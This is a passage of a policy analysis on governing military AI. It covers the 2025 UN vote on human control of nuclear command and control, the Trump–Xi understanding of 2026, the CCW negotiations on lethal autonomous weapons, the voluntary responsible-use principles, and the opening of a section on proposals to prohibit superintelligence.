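On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

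The United States, Britain, France and China had all affirmed some version of human control, so their refusal to support the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) needs explaining. They may have objected to the resolution's requirements, its language about disarmament, or the forum that produced it. Its text can be compared clause by clause with what they had already accepted.

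| Part of the text | What the Assembly wanted | Compared with earlier promises |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Recognition that only the elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee, and that reducing risks is no substitute for it | Nothing like it in the Lima sentence |
| Paragraph 1 | Human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | Much wider than Lima; closer to the British and French promise, which covers "critical" actions |
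| Paragraph 2 | Published doctrines stating that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and voluntary reports on how states ensure this | The principle matches Lima; publishing and reporting are new |
| Paragraph 3 | Common understandings and confidence-building measures, developed in disarmament forums | Lima had no follow-up |
| Paragraph 4 | A place on the Assembly's agenda in 2026 | New |

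The United States, Britain and France objected partly to the content. According to RSIS, they explained that they could not support a text that ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command and control. The complaint is accurate, since the preamble has a good deal on hallucinations, bias and shortened response times but acknowledges benefits only for verifying disarmament. Still, none of the four numbered paragraphs prohibits AI in warning or planning, so the three governments were objecting mainly to emphasis, and perhaps to what later resolutions might build on it. China's reasoning was similar, according to RSIS.

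Pakistan raised different objections, which partly conflicted with these. It thought the text missed risks outside command and control and overlooked how much nuclear states differ in running these systems and in what they reveal about them.

Russia and the United States cared most about the forum. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States showed its position most clearly when it voted on a different resolution, about military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, the American delegation promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. The United States had voted for a similar general resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), so the new administration had reversed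 American policy on the forum. Britain, France and China were not among the ten states that opposed the general resolution or abstained on it, so they evidently found a UN discussion of military AI tolerable.

The words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appear in three of the four numbered paragraphs. No government objected to them in the explanations that RSIS reports, but another vote on the same day suggests that they influenced who supported the text. The Assembly also passed its yearly resolution in favour of the TPNW, by 119 votes to 45 with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution received almost the same number of votes in favour, as would be expected if it appealed mainly to governments that already wanted disarmament.

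Of the 45 states that voted against the ban treaty, at least 36 did not vote against human control over nuclear systems. Presumably most of them abstained. These governments were willing to reject abolition openly but were less comfortable voting against human control.

No single explanation covers all nine nuclear-armed states, and the most persuasive account combines several. Several governments that accept human control over launch did not want other states to define it for them in a disarmament text that also asked them to publish doctrine. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, concludes that they voted no to avoid future commitments that might constrain their strategy. RSIS also thinks they were guarding against new expectations, which implies they believed even a non-binding text would have some effect.

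None of the reported explanations, including those from opponents in the vote, argued that a machine should be free to decide on a launch. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning about excuses, this is modest evidence that the core of the norm exists.

In this vote, the narrow norm also worked as a precedent rather than an excuse. The Assembly quoted the Lima affirmation and urged other nuclear states to make similar declarations, and the sponsors used a small promise to ask for a larger one. The nuclear-armed states did not agree, though I doubt a demanding text would have done better without Lima to quote.

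The subject was due to return to the Assembly's agenda in the session that opened in September 2026, and TPNW members made much the same request at their review conference in December.

### Washington replaces its own rule

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, mainly to speed up adoption. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" and give staff the most advanced models without delay, and it requires the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance".

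The framework that barred agencies from taking humans out of decisions about using nuclear weapons was a companion to Biden's memorandum, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance. The public text of the new memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons. A classified annex was due by early September and may contain a replacement. If it does, the United States still has a rule, but voters and other governments can no longer read it.

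Trump does not seem to have been aiming at the nuclear clause. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) objects that Biden's document imposed "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, criticizes the change mainly on civil liberties grounds. The new text also keeps some general protection for human authority. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct them, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals.

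Some of that control is over suppliers, however. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. This would make it harder for a company to enforce its own limit on military use, for instance by switching off a model. Human control in this sense means control by commanders, with fewer people outside the chain of command able to stop them.

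Congress passed its 2024 statement of policy into law, so a president cannot repeal it by memorandum. But a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition that allowed no waivers.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on limits to military AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne carries the Reuters report of the interview, in which Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

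- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

"SI" is the administration's abbreviation of "super intelligence", its term for AI.

The three versions would have very different effects. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a port by 500 drones, which then choose their own targets. The first version seems to forbid this, because the drones make hundreds of decisions without a human. Under the second, the answer depends on whether the attack counts as a major action and whether one approval at the start keeps the drones from being autonomous. The third allows it, because a human was involved in the launch.

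"Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, because it covers someone who presses a button when a prompt appears on a screen.

Beijing's account does not confirm the agreement. *Xi meets Trump* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is broader than anything Bessent described, but it is only Xi's remark about what the countries should do, and it does not mention military operations. Xinhua does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which might or might not include AI. The Trump remarks it reports concern bilateral relations and Taiwan.

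Xinhua does not contradict Bessent either, and official summaries leave out a great deal. The most likely explanation is probably that the two leaders said compatible things about human control and Bessent described this as an agreement. He said "it says that both sides agree", which may refer to a written text. But Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

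Meanwhile, the two governments were competing hard. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. Bessent insisted that the competition would not affect the understanding, and said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump's rejection of global AI regulation, reported on the day the leaders met in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), is consistent with what American diplomats told the UN a year earlier, that they would discuss military AI with other countries but not under UN rules. In the same week, American and Russian opposition weakened the outcome of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

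### How far the rule has lasted and spread

The Lima affirmation was unlikely to survive a change of government. It was a political commitment by a president with two months left in office, and his successor, Donald Trump, withdrew much of his AI policy. Yet 22 months after Trump took office, his Treasury secretary was presenting a similar idea as one of Trump's own successes. That may help the idea last, because governments defend their own achievements more readily than their predecessors'.

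This is weaker than it sounds, because Trump never had to give anything up to keep the rule. The rule has also not been tested in a crisis between the two countries, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, when keeping a promise to wait for a human could put a country at a disadvantage.

| Date | Who | What humans must control or take part in | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Published political commitment |
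| October 2024 | United States | Much the same, including decisions to stop | Domestic rule, rescinded in June 2026 |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | One sentence after a summit |
| December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding UN resolution |
| November 2026 | United States and, by its account, China | Launching major military operations | Described in an interview |

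Acceptance has widened very little among the states that matter most. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed a specific rule on nuclear use. India took a more general position, telling the UN in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI. Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, has joined neither the Lima nor the Shenzhen understanding, so the rule doesn't cover much of the risk that a machine's error could start a nuclear war.

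The rule has expanded from nuclear weapons to every major military operation. In principle this is a large step, and the kind of expansion that supporters of narrow norms hope for. But as the rule expanded, its wording became looser and the evidence that China agrees to it became weaker. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deepened through lists of controlled goods and wider inspections that made existing duties more exact, but this rule has had no similar development.

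Such work could take place in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### Whether it restrains the armed forces

The hardest of the four tests is whether either military would have behaved differently without the rule. Sullivan's answer in Lima suggests that the American government did not think so at the time. Evidence about what the armed forces want from AI supports the same conclusion. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a think tank, compared American, Chinese and Russian sources on AI in nuclear command and control, and the Observer Research Foundation reproduces her findings.

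| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Better warning and attack assessment | Better strategic early warning | Faster detection of threats and prediction of damage |
| Command | Advanced decision support and integrated planning | Command and decision-making as a main area for defence AI | Decision support, already in use, and help with planning retaliation |
| Targeting | Better targeting | Better targeting and missile guidance | Better target recognition by radar |

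The Lima affirmation permits every entry in this table, as long as a person takes the final decision. Russia's interest in retaliation planning comes closest to breaching that condition, which Russia has not accepted. Strategic experts in the Chinese discussion also warn against trusting AI too much, so some of China's restraint may come from military caution that predates any promise to the United States.

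By the standard of depth that Downs and colleagues propose, the affirmation is about as shallow as a commitment can be. The broader American rule was deeper because it required a human in actions that inform a nuclear decision, and so covered warning and decision support, where armed forces do want to use AI. The affirmation has a successor, while the American rule no longer appears in published policy. One case cannot establish a pattern, and the rule seems to have been repealed for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons, but this is what one would expect if governments keep the commitments that constrain them least.

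The affirmation has two reasonable defences. First, it reassures rival governments. Even if leaders already want to keep the launch decision for themselves, as Reiter's work suggests, a government that feared an automatic Chinese or American response might be tempted to automate its own. Second, a promise that is easy to make now can constrain governments later. An officer in the 2030s who has watched AI read sensor data better than people for years might see the human as the weakest part of the system, but would then have to argue against a rule that two rival governments had already endorsed.

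Both defences depend on the rule being specific enough for officials to notice a breach. RSIS lists some open questions, including what human control means, what counts as oversight and how anyone can be held accountable for systems that governments keep secret. A published doctrine of the kind the General Assembly requested would answer some of these without helping an enemy much. Governments could, for example, state how many people must confirm a warning before it reaches a president, or promise that no system will recommend a launch without showing the evidence behind it.

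Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up most of their time. A joint text there would matter more than another interview, even if it only repeated the Lima sentence, because it would settle whether China accepts the wider rule and give staff officers in both countries the same wording.

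## The autonomous weapons treaty campaign and the responsible-use principles

It was easy for governments to promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch, because hardly any wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But many armed forces want machines that choose targets in conventional war, because these weapons can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. Some governments want a treaty to limit these weapons, others prefer voluntary principles for the responsible use of military AI, and many support both.

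### What the campaign asks for

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action have existed for decades. One is Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars when it detects their signals. Campaigners worry more about cheap machines that seek out and attack people.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations formed in 2012, first demanded a ban on all fully autonomous weapons before armies could deploy them. It now wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that their users cannot meaningfully control, and regulate the others.

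ICRC (2026), from the Red Cross, has a similar list. It recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. A house or bridge that becomes a target only because soldiers are using it would not qualify. These rules could allow a drone that hunts tanks but not one that hunts soldiers.

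The proposed treaty is therefore closer to a set of narrow use norms with legal force than to a comprehensive ban like the TPNW. The United States and Russia still oppose it, so the breadth of a rule cannot be their only objection. They also object to taking on any new legal duties.

### Twelve years of talks

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Members add protocols on particular weapons to this framework, and its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

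The CCW works by consensus, so in practice any member can block a decision. This favors opponents of a treaty, because failed talks produce no new rule. Supporters can block a weak text, but then they get no new rule either.

The expert group's formal task has changed slowly. In 2021 members told it to "elaborate, by consensus" possible measures, the wording recorded in GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 they asked for a "set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In November 2026 the task became to "elaborate" an instrument, whose legal force is still undecided.

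The group drafted its elements in a "rolling text" that the Dutch chair revised from session to session. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that members had agreed on nothing until they had agreed on everything, so a government could accept a paragraph for two years and remove it in the last week. Something close to this happened. In September 2026, as Le Poidevin reported from Geneva, opposition from the United States and Russia raised doubts that there would be any agreed document at all. The group did adopt a report by consensus on 4 September, but only after the two countries had deleted or softened widely supported provisions. A person familiar with the talks called it "death by a thousand paper cuts", according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. (Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which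 campaigns for a treaty. His accounts of the closed meetings are the most detailed ones, but they come from one side.)

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the most useful summary of the agreed elements that survived. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. Under these elements, states should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the operation's scale, target types, duration and area, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

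The elements contain no agreed list of forbidden weapons. The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had left out prohibitions on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second prohibition had wide support.

### What the votes show

The UN General Assembly decides by majority and no country has a veto, so its votes show what most governments will endorse. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

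| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolutions became more demanding, while support for them barely changed. The first mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems", and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). China abstained. The United States reversed its position when the government changed in Washington, and in 2025 the reversal extended to other UN resolutions on military AI.

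A vote for "an instrument" does not commit a state to joining a treaty, and support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific.

| What states did | How many |
|---|---|
| Voted in October 2026 for moving to negotiations on an instrument | 163 |
| Expressed support at some point for a legally binding instrument | 130 |
| Supported a binding instrument by the middle of the November conference | 98 |
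| Accepted the expert group's text, by September, as a basis for negotiations | 76 |
| Backed a one-year deadline for a new protocol | About 12 |

The middle three figures come from the campaign, through Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* and *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring arm. The smaller groups do not fit entirely within the larger ones, since the CCW has 128 parties and the UN has 193 members. Of the 76 states that accepted the text, 70 belong to the CCW. That is more than half of its members, but the CCW does not decide by majority.

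Opponents of a binding instrument are also unusually active in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that Russia spoke most often in the March 2026 session and the United States fourth most often. Eight of the 26 most active delegations opposed a binding instrument. These governments evidently take the talks seriously enough to work hard on wording that had no legal force.

Treaty advocates also cite public support. A poll published in October 2026 by the Future of Life Institute found that 94 percent of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control AI weapons. Like most such polls, it did not make people weigh a treaty against their own soldiers' safety or rivals' weapons, which both reduced opposition to autonomous weapons in Horowitz's experiments.

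### The conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what came next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the group negotiate a new protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower version that would finish in 2028.

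On 4 November, the United States argued instead for a non-binding text, because governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and tactics changed. It added that well-designed autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in one year |
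| Peru's Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American point about speed is fair. But a voluntary text is also easy to abandon, and the United States had declined to endorse the latest military AI principles nine months earlier.

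Russia obstructed the conference from the first day. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, which forced them to cancel some formal meetings and do much of the work in private. A clear majority at first supported Schialer's plan for a protocol, but by Thursday evening all its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed on the last night. On Friday afternoon it provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposal on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument,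 including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer called for legally binding provisions, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed.

Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. Diplomats often lack instructions and also often claim to lack them as a tactic, and outsiders cannot tell which happened here. The United States obtained most of what it wanted, while Russia made the final objections. Løvold holds both countries responsible, as did activists, according to the Associated Press.

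The conference ended early on 21 November. Under its final document, the expert group will write an instrument that specifies how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the group must agree on its report by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

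The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) quotes a pro-treaty diplomat who found it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that a mandate without a protocol as its goal would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Ten days of meetings cost only $348,700, so the greater concern is that armies will have two more years to buy and use these weapons.

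The supporters accepted the mandate anyway. If they had blocked it, the CCW would have had no mandate on the subject, and they had no other forum ready.

### What the principles ask for

The responsible-use principles began in the CCW, whose members adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus in 2019. None of the eleven bans building a particular weapon. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. Commanders should use the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and states should carry out legal reviews of new weapons, assess risks and guard against theft by terrorists. One principle is to avoid describing the weapons as if they were human, and another is to avoid hampering peaceful uses of the technology.

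The United States launched a wider text in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It applies to all military AI, including software that plans, predicts or recommends. Under the final version of November 2023, an army that buys target-recognition software should define its purpose, test it throughout its life, document how it works, and train operators well enough that they do not simply defer to it. Senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences. Engineers should reduce unintended bias and ensure that people can switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

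The first draft also repeated the 2022 promise of human control over nuclear decisions, which the final version left out. The public record doesn't fully explain why, but the change made the text easier to sign for governments that didn't want to discuss nuclear weapons.

The Netherlands and South Korea led a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The Hague summit of February 2023 produced a short, general "Call to Action". The Seoul summit of September 2024 produced a "Blueprint for Action", which was more concrete and included the nuclear promise. The summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 produced 20 principles on topics including human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. It also encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, where national security allowed.

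Suppose an army develops a swarm of small drones that searches a town and kills anyone who appears to be carrying a rifle. Under the responsible-use principles, the army should review the swarm's legality, test it, train its operators, install an off switch and have a senior official approve it. If the swarm passes, the army may use it. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would ban the swarm however well it performed, because it targets people.

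### Who signed

| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | All CCW members, by consensus | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 at the close, about 45 later | No | No |

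Russia joined only the first of these. China and the United States, the two major AI powers, both accepted the vaguest texts. China dropped out when the REAIM document became more specific, and the United States did so after a change of government.

The fall in endorsements at A Coruña was too large for the American absence alone to explain. More than 60 states had endorsed the Seoul document, but about 45 endorsed its successor, some after taking weeks to decide. Some governments may have needed longer to get approval at home. Others may have seen less reason to accept limits that neither leading power accepted. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments at the summit faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries moved fast. In Granovetter's terms, when an early adopter leaves, the number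 of participants can fall below the thresholds at which others are willing to join.

This weakens the idea that small commitments keep the major powers committed. After the change of government in Washington, the United States kept its promise about nuclear launch, at least in words, but stopped supporting the broader responsible-use principles. No president wants to delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The principles called for testing, documentation and oversight, which take time and money, and the Trump administration wanted to speed up the adoption of military AI.

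### Whether the principles changed anything

Well-documented cases of a government cancelling a weapon, changing a purchase or rewriting its doctrine because of these principles are hard to find. The countries that wrote the principles mostly based them on policies they already had. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and its ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO adopted its own principles in 2021. The Pentagon updated its directive in January 2023, a few weeks before the United States launched the Political Declaration, which Breaking Defense (2023) describes as a set of non-binding best practices drawn from Pentagon policy. The United States was therefore asking other countries to do what it already said it did, so the declaration required little or no change in its own policy.

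Countries without a policy might have gained more. A small defence ministry that endorses the declaration gets a ready-made checklist, and officials from the endorsing states met in 2024 to compare how they applied it. Any such effect would appear in procurement rules and training courses that governments seldom publish. The declaration doesn't require endorsing states to report on compliance, so even a diligent government has little reason to show what it changed.

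The clearest effect was that military AI became a regular subject at the UN General Assembly after the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, took it there in 2024. This counts as a spread of the norms, even though the United States voted against the following year's resolution.

The treaty campaign has not changed practice in any obvious way either. It has won support from a large majority of states and produced a lot of text, but no binding rules.

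### Autonomous weapons in current wars

There is less evidence about autonomous weapons in battle than the debate suggests. Reuters (2026) refers to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf. In many of these semi-autonomous systems, a person still chooses the target. According to the Associated Press, activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few cases, but that armies have not deployed them widely.

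The best-known early case is from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether the drones had attacked on their own or whether anyone had died as a result.

In Ukraine, jamming creates the pressure for more autonomy. A pilot who steers a drone by radio often loses the signal just before impact, so engineers on both sides have added software that locks onto a chosen target and flies the last stretch. Because the pilot has picked the specific target and the moment of attack, this software would probably fall outside the expert group's definition, while software that lets a drone look for its own target after losing contact would meet it. It may be impossible to tell from the wreckage which kind a drone used. Løvold refers to reports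 from August 2026 that linked civilian deaths in Ukraine to autonomous weapons.

In Gaza, Israeli forces have used software that recommends people and buildings as targets for human officers to approve. Critics argue that the officers had too little time to check the recommendations. Israel says that people make the decisions. Either way, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it, although the software's errors could kill more people than a malfunctioning drone would. The Political Declaration applies to all military AI, including this software, and specifically warns about over-reliance on machines, but Israel has not endorsed it.

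According to Breaking Defense's summary, the United States preferred principles to a treaty partly because a weapons treaty would restrict only the states that obeyed it and would ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms elsewhere in the armed forces. The second argument is persuasive, but it supports having rules for both weapons and other military algorithms. It doesn't justify leaving drones that hunt people without a specific prohibition.

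### How the two tracks fed each other

Pressure for a treaty probably helped produce the principles. In 2017 France and Germany proposed a political declaration at the CCW as a middle way between a treaty and nothing. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a mandate to negotiate binding rules. A few states, including the United States and Russia, would not agree, so the group agreed on the guiding principles instead. When the United States presented its own declaration in 2023, a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument.

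Timing alone is weak evidence, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to spread its standards, such as wanting allies whose systems it can trust in joint operations. The American record in 2026 is better evidence. In February the United States declined to endorse voluntary principles in A Coruña, where the alternative was to sign nothing, but in November it proposed voluntary guidelines in Geneva, where the alternative might have been a treaty. We would expect this if the threat of binding rules makes a government more willing to accept voluntary ones.

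The principles also seem to have influenced the treaty drafts, since much of the text the expert group agreed on in September 2026 closely resembles the wording of earlier voluntary principles.

| Earlier text | Elements agreed in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accountability cannot pass to machines (2019 principles) | Responsibility for use cannot pass to machines |
| Responsible chain of human command (2019 principles) | Use under responsible human command and control |
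| Reduce bias, and train operators not to over-trust the system (Political Declaration) | Measures against biased data and models and against automation bias |
| Ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves (Political Declaration) | Ability to stop or disable the weapon where feasible |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale (ICRC position, 2021) | Limits on the same four things |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence, since the same states wrote both texts in the same forum. Engineers and lawyers had discussed automation bias long before 2023, so the similarity in the third row could come from a common source. The last row came from the treaty side. Influence also ran in the other direction. In 2023 the United States and several allies submitted "draft articles" to the CCW that used the campaigners' structure, with headings for prohibitions and regulations, although the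 prohibitions largely restated existing law.

The borrowing helped the treaty campaign by giving the group a text that every member could adopt, and 76 states had already accepted a similar draft as a basis for negotiations. It may have helped the treaty's opponents more, because a group that works by consensus can fill a document with agreed language about responsibility and command chains without deciding which weapons to forbid. The ICRC's complaint describes roughly that outcome.

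Some evidence here supports the objection that narrow norms legitimize what they leave out. The United States argued in November that existing law is enough and that nobody had shown a need for more. A decade of agreed statements that humanitarian law applies fully makes that argument easier to make. But Russia makes the same argument and has not endorsed any principles since 2019. Both governments also held this view before the principles existed, so the principles are more likely to have given them language to justify their refusal than to have caused it.

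SIPRI (2025) argues that the choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one is a false dichotomy, because governments' positions are more nuanced than the ones they express in meetings. It also sees a missed opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussions of military AI. Several governments already work on both. Austria, one of the treaty's main sponsors, also endorsed the Political Declaration. In November the American government combined the two less helpfully, announcing the Shenzhen understanding while resisting binding rules in Geneva.

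### A treaty without the major powers

After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about regulating AI weapons would have to do it elsewhere, and Farge reports that some observers and former military officers think states should consider a process outside the CCW. This is procedurally simple. A group of governments can convene its own conference, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions, or the General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the TPNW. A resolution calling for negotiations on some kind of instrument has just received 163 votes.

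The best argument for staying with the CCW is the protocol its members adopted in 1995 against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all joined, and 111 states belonged to it by May 2026. The protocol was narrow and left rangefinders, target designators and other military lasers alone. Few generals thought they needed a blinding weapon. Autonomous weapons have far more military value and are already in use, so the conditions that made that protocol possible are mostly missing.

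Keeping the talks in the CCW would also not guarantee that the major powers are bound, because CCW protocols bind only the states that join them. Even if Russia and the United States allowed a protocol through in 2028, neither would have to ratify it. The consensus rule lets them shape the text without obliging them to accept it, so supporters could agree to a weaker treaty to keep both powers in the talks and still not get their signatures.

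A treaty made elsewhere could contain the two prohibitions that the experts left out and define what human control requires. Its effect on states that do not join is much less certain. The landmine ban influenced American policy for years, but stigma depends on showing that someone broke the rule, and a strike by an autonomous weapon looks much like any other. 日本時事新聞 objects that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. A similar concern about Russia recently led some governments to leave the mine ban.

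American allies would face a second difficulty because their forces train and fight alongside American ones. The TPNW's rule against assistance keeps NATO countries out. The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to join operations with states outside it, and many NATO countries belong to it. Drafters who want European states and their arms industries in an autonomous weapons treaty would probably copy that provision, though it would somewhat weaken the stigma against the weapons.

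Supporters need not choose at once between the CCW and a separate treaty process, since the campaign for a full landmine ban moved outside the CCW only months after CCW members had tightened the convention's landmine protocol. CCW sessions will take up only ten days a year, so the same diplomats could attend them while drafting a treaty elsewhere. Russia and the United States might then stop cooperating in Geneva, but they have so far refused even to call the talks a negotiation, so little cooperation would be lost. The bigger risk is that only states without such weapons join the treaty, and that the hundred or so governments that now support binding rules then lose interest.

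Waiting until 2028 also has a drawback, because armies will by then have bought more of these weapons and trained people to depend on them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that if states wait, they will reach a stage where it is "too late". The group next meets on 1 March 2027. If Russia will not discuss prohibitions there, supporters will have little reason to work only in Geneva during the second year of the mandate.

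## Calls to prohibit superintelligence and narrower red lines for frontier AI

The governments in Geneva are arguing about weapons that armies already buy, while campaigners against superintelligence want states to forbid it before anyone builds it, because they think building it once could kill everyone. Other people worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, ask for less. Some want a short list of things no AI system should ever do, and others want companies to promise to stop at certain danger points.

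### The Statement on Superintelligence

The campaign's best-known text, the statement of October 2025, is a single sentence. A treaty would need much more detail, including who decides that scientists agree on safety, how to measure public buy-in, and when a developer has started work on superintelligence.

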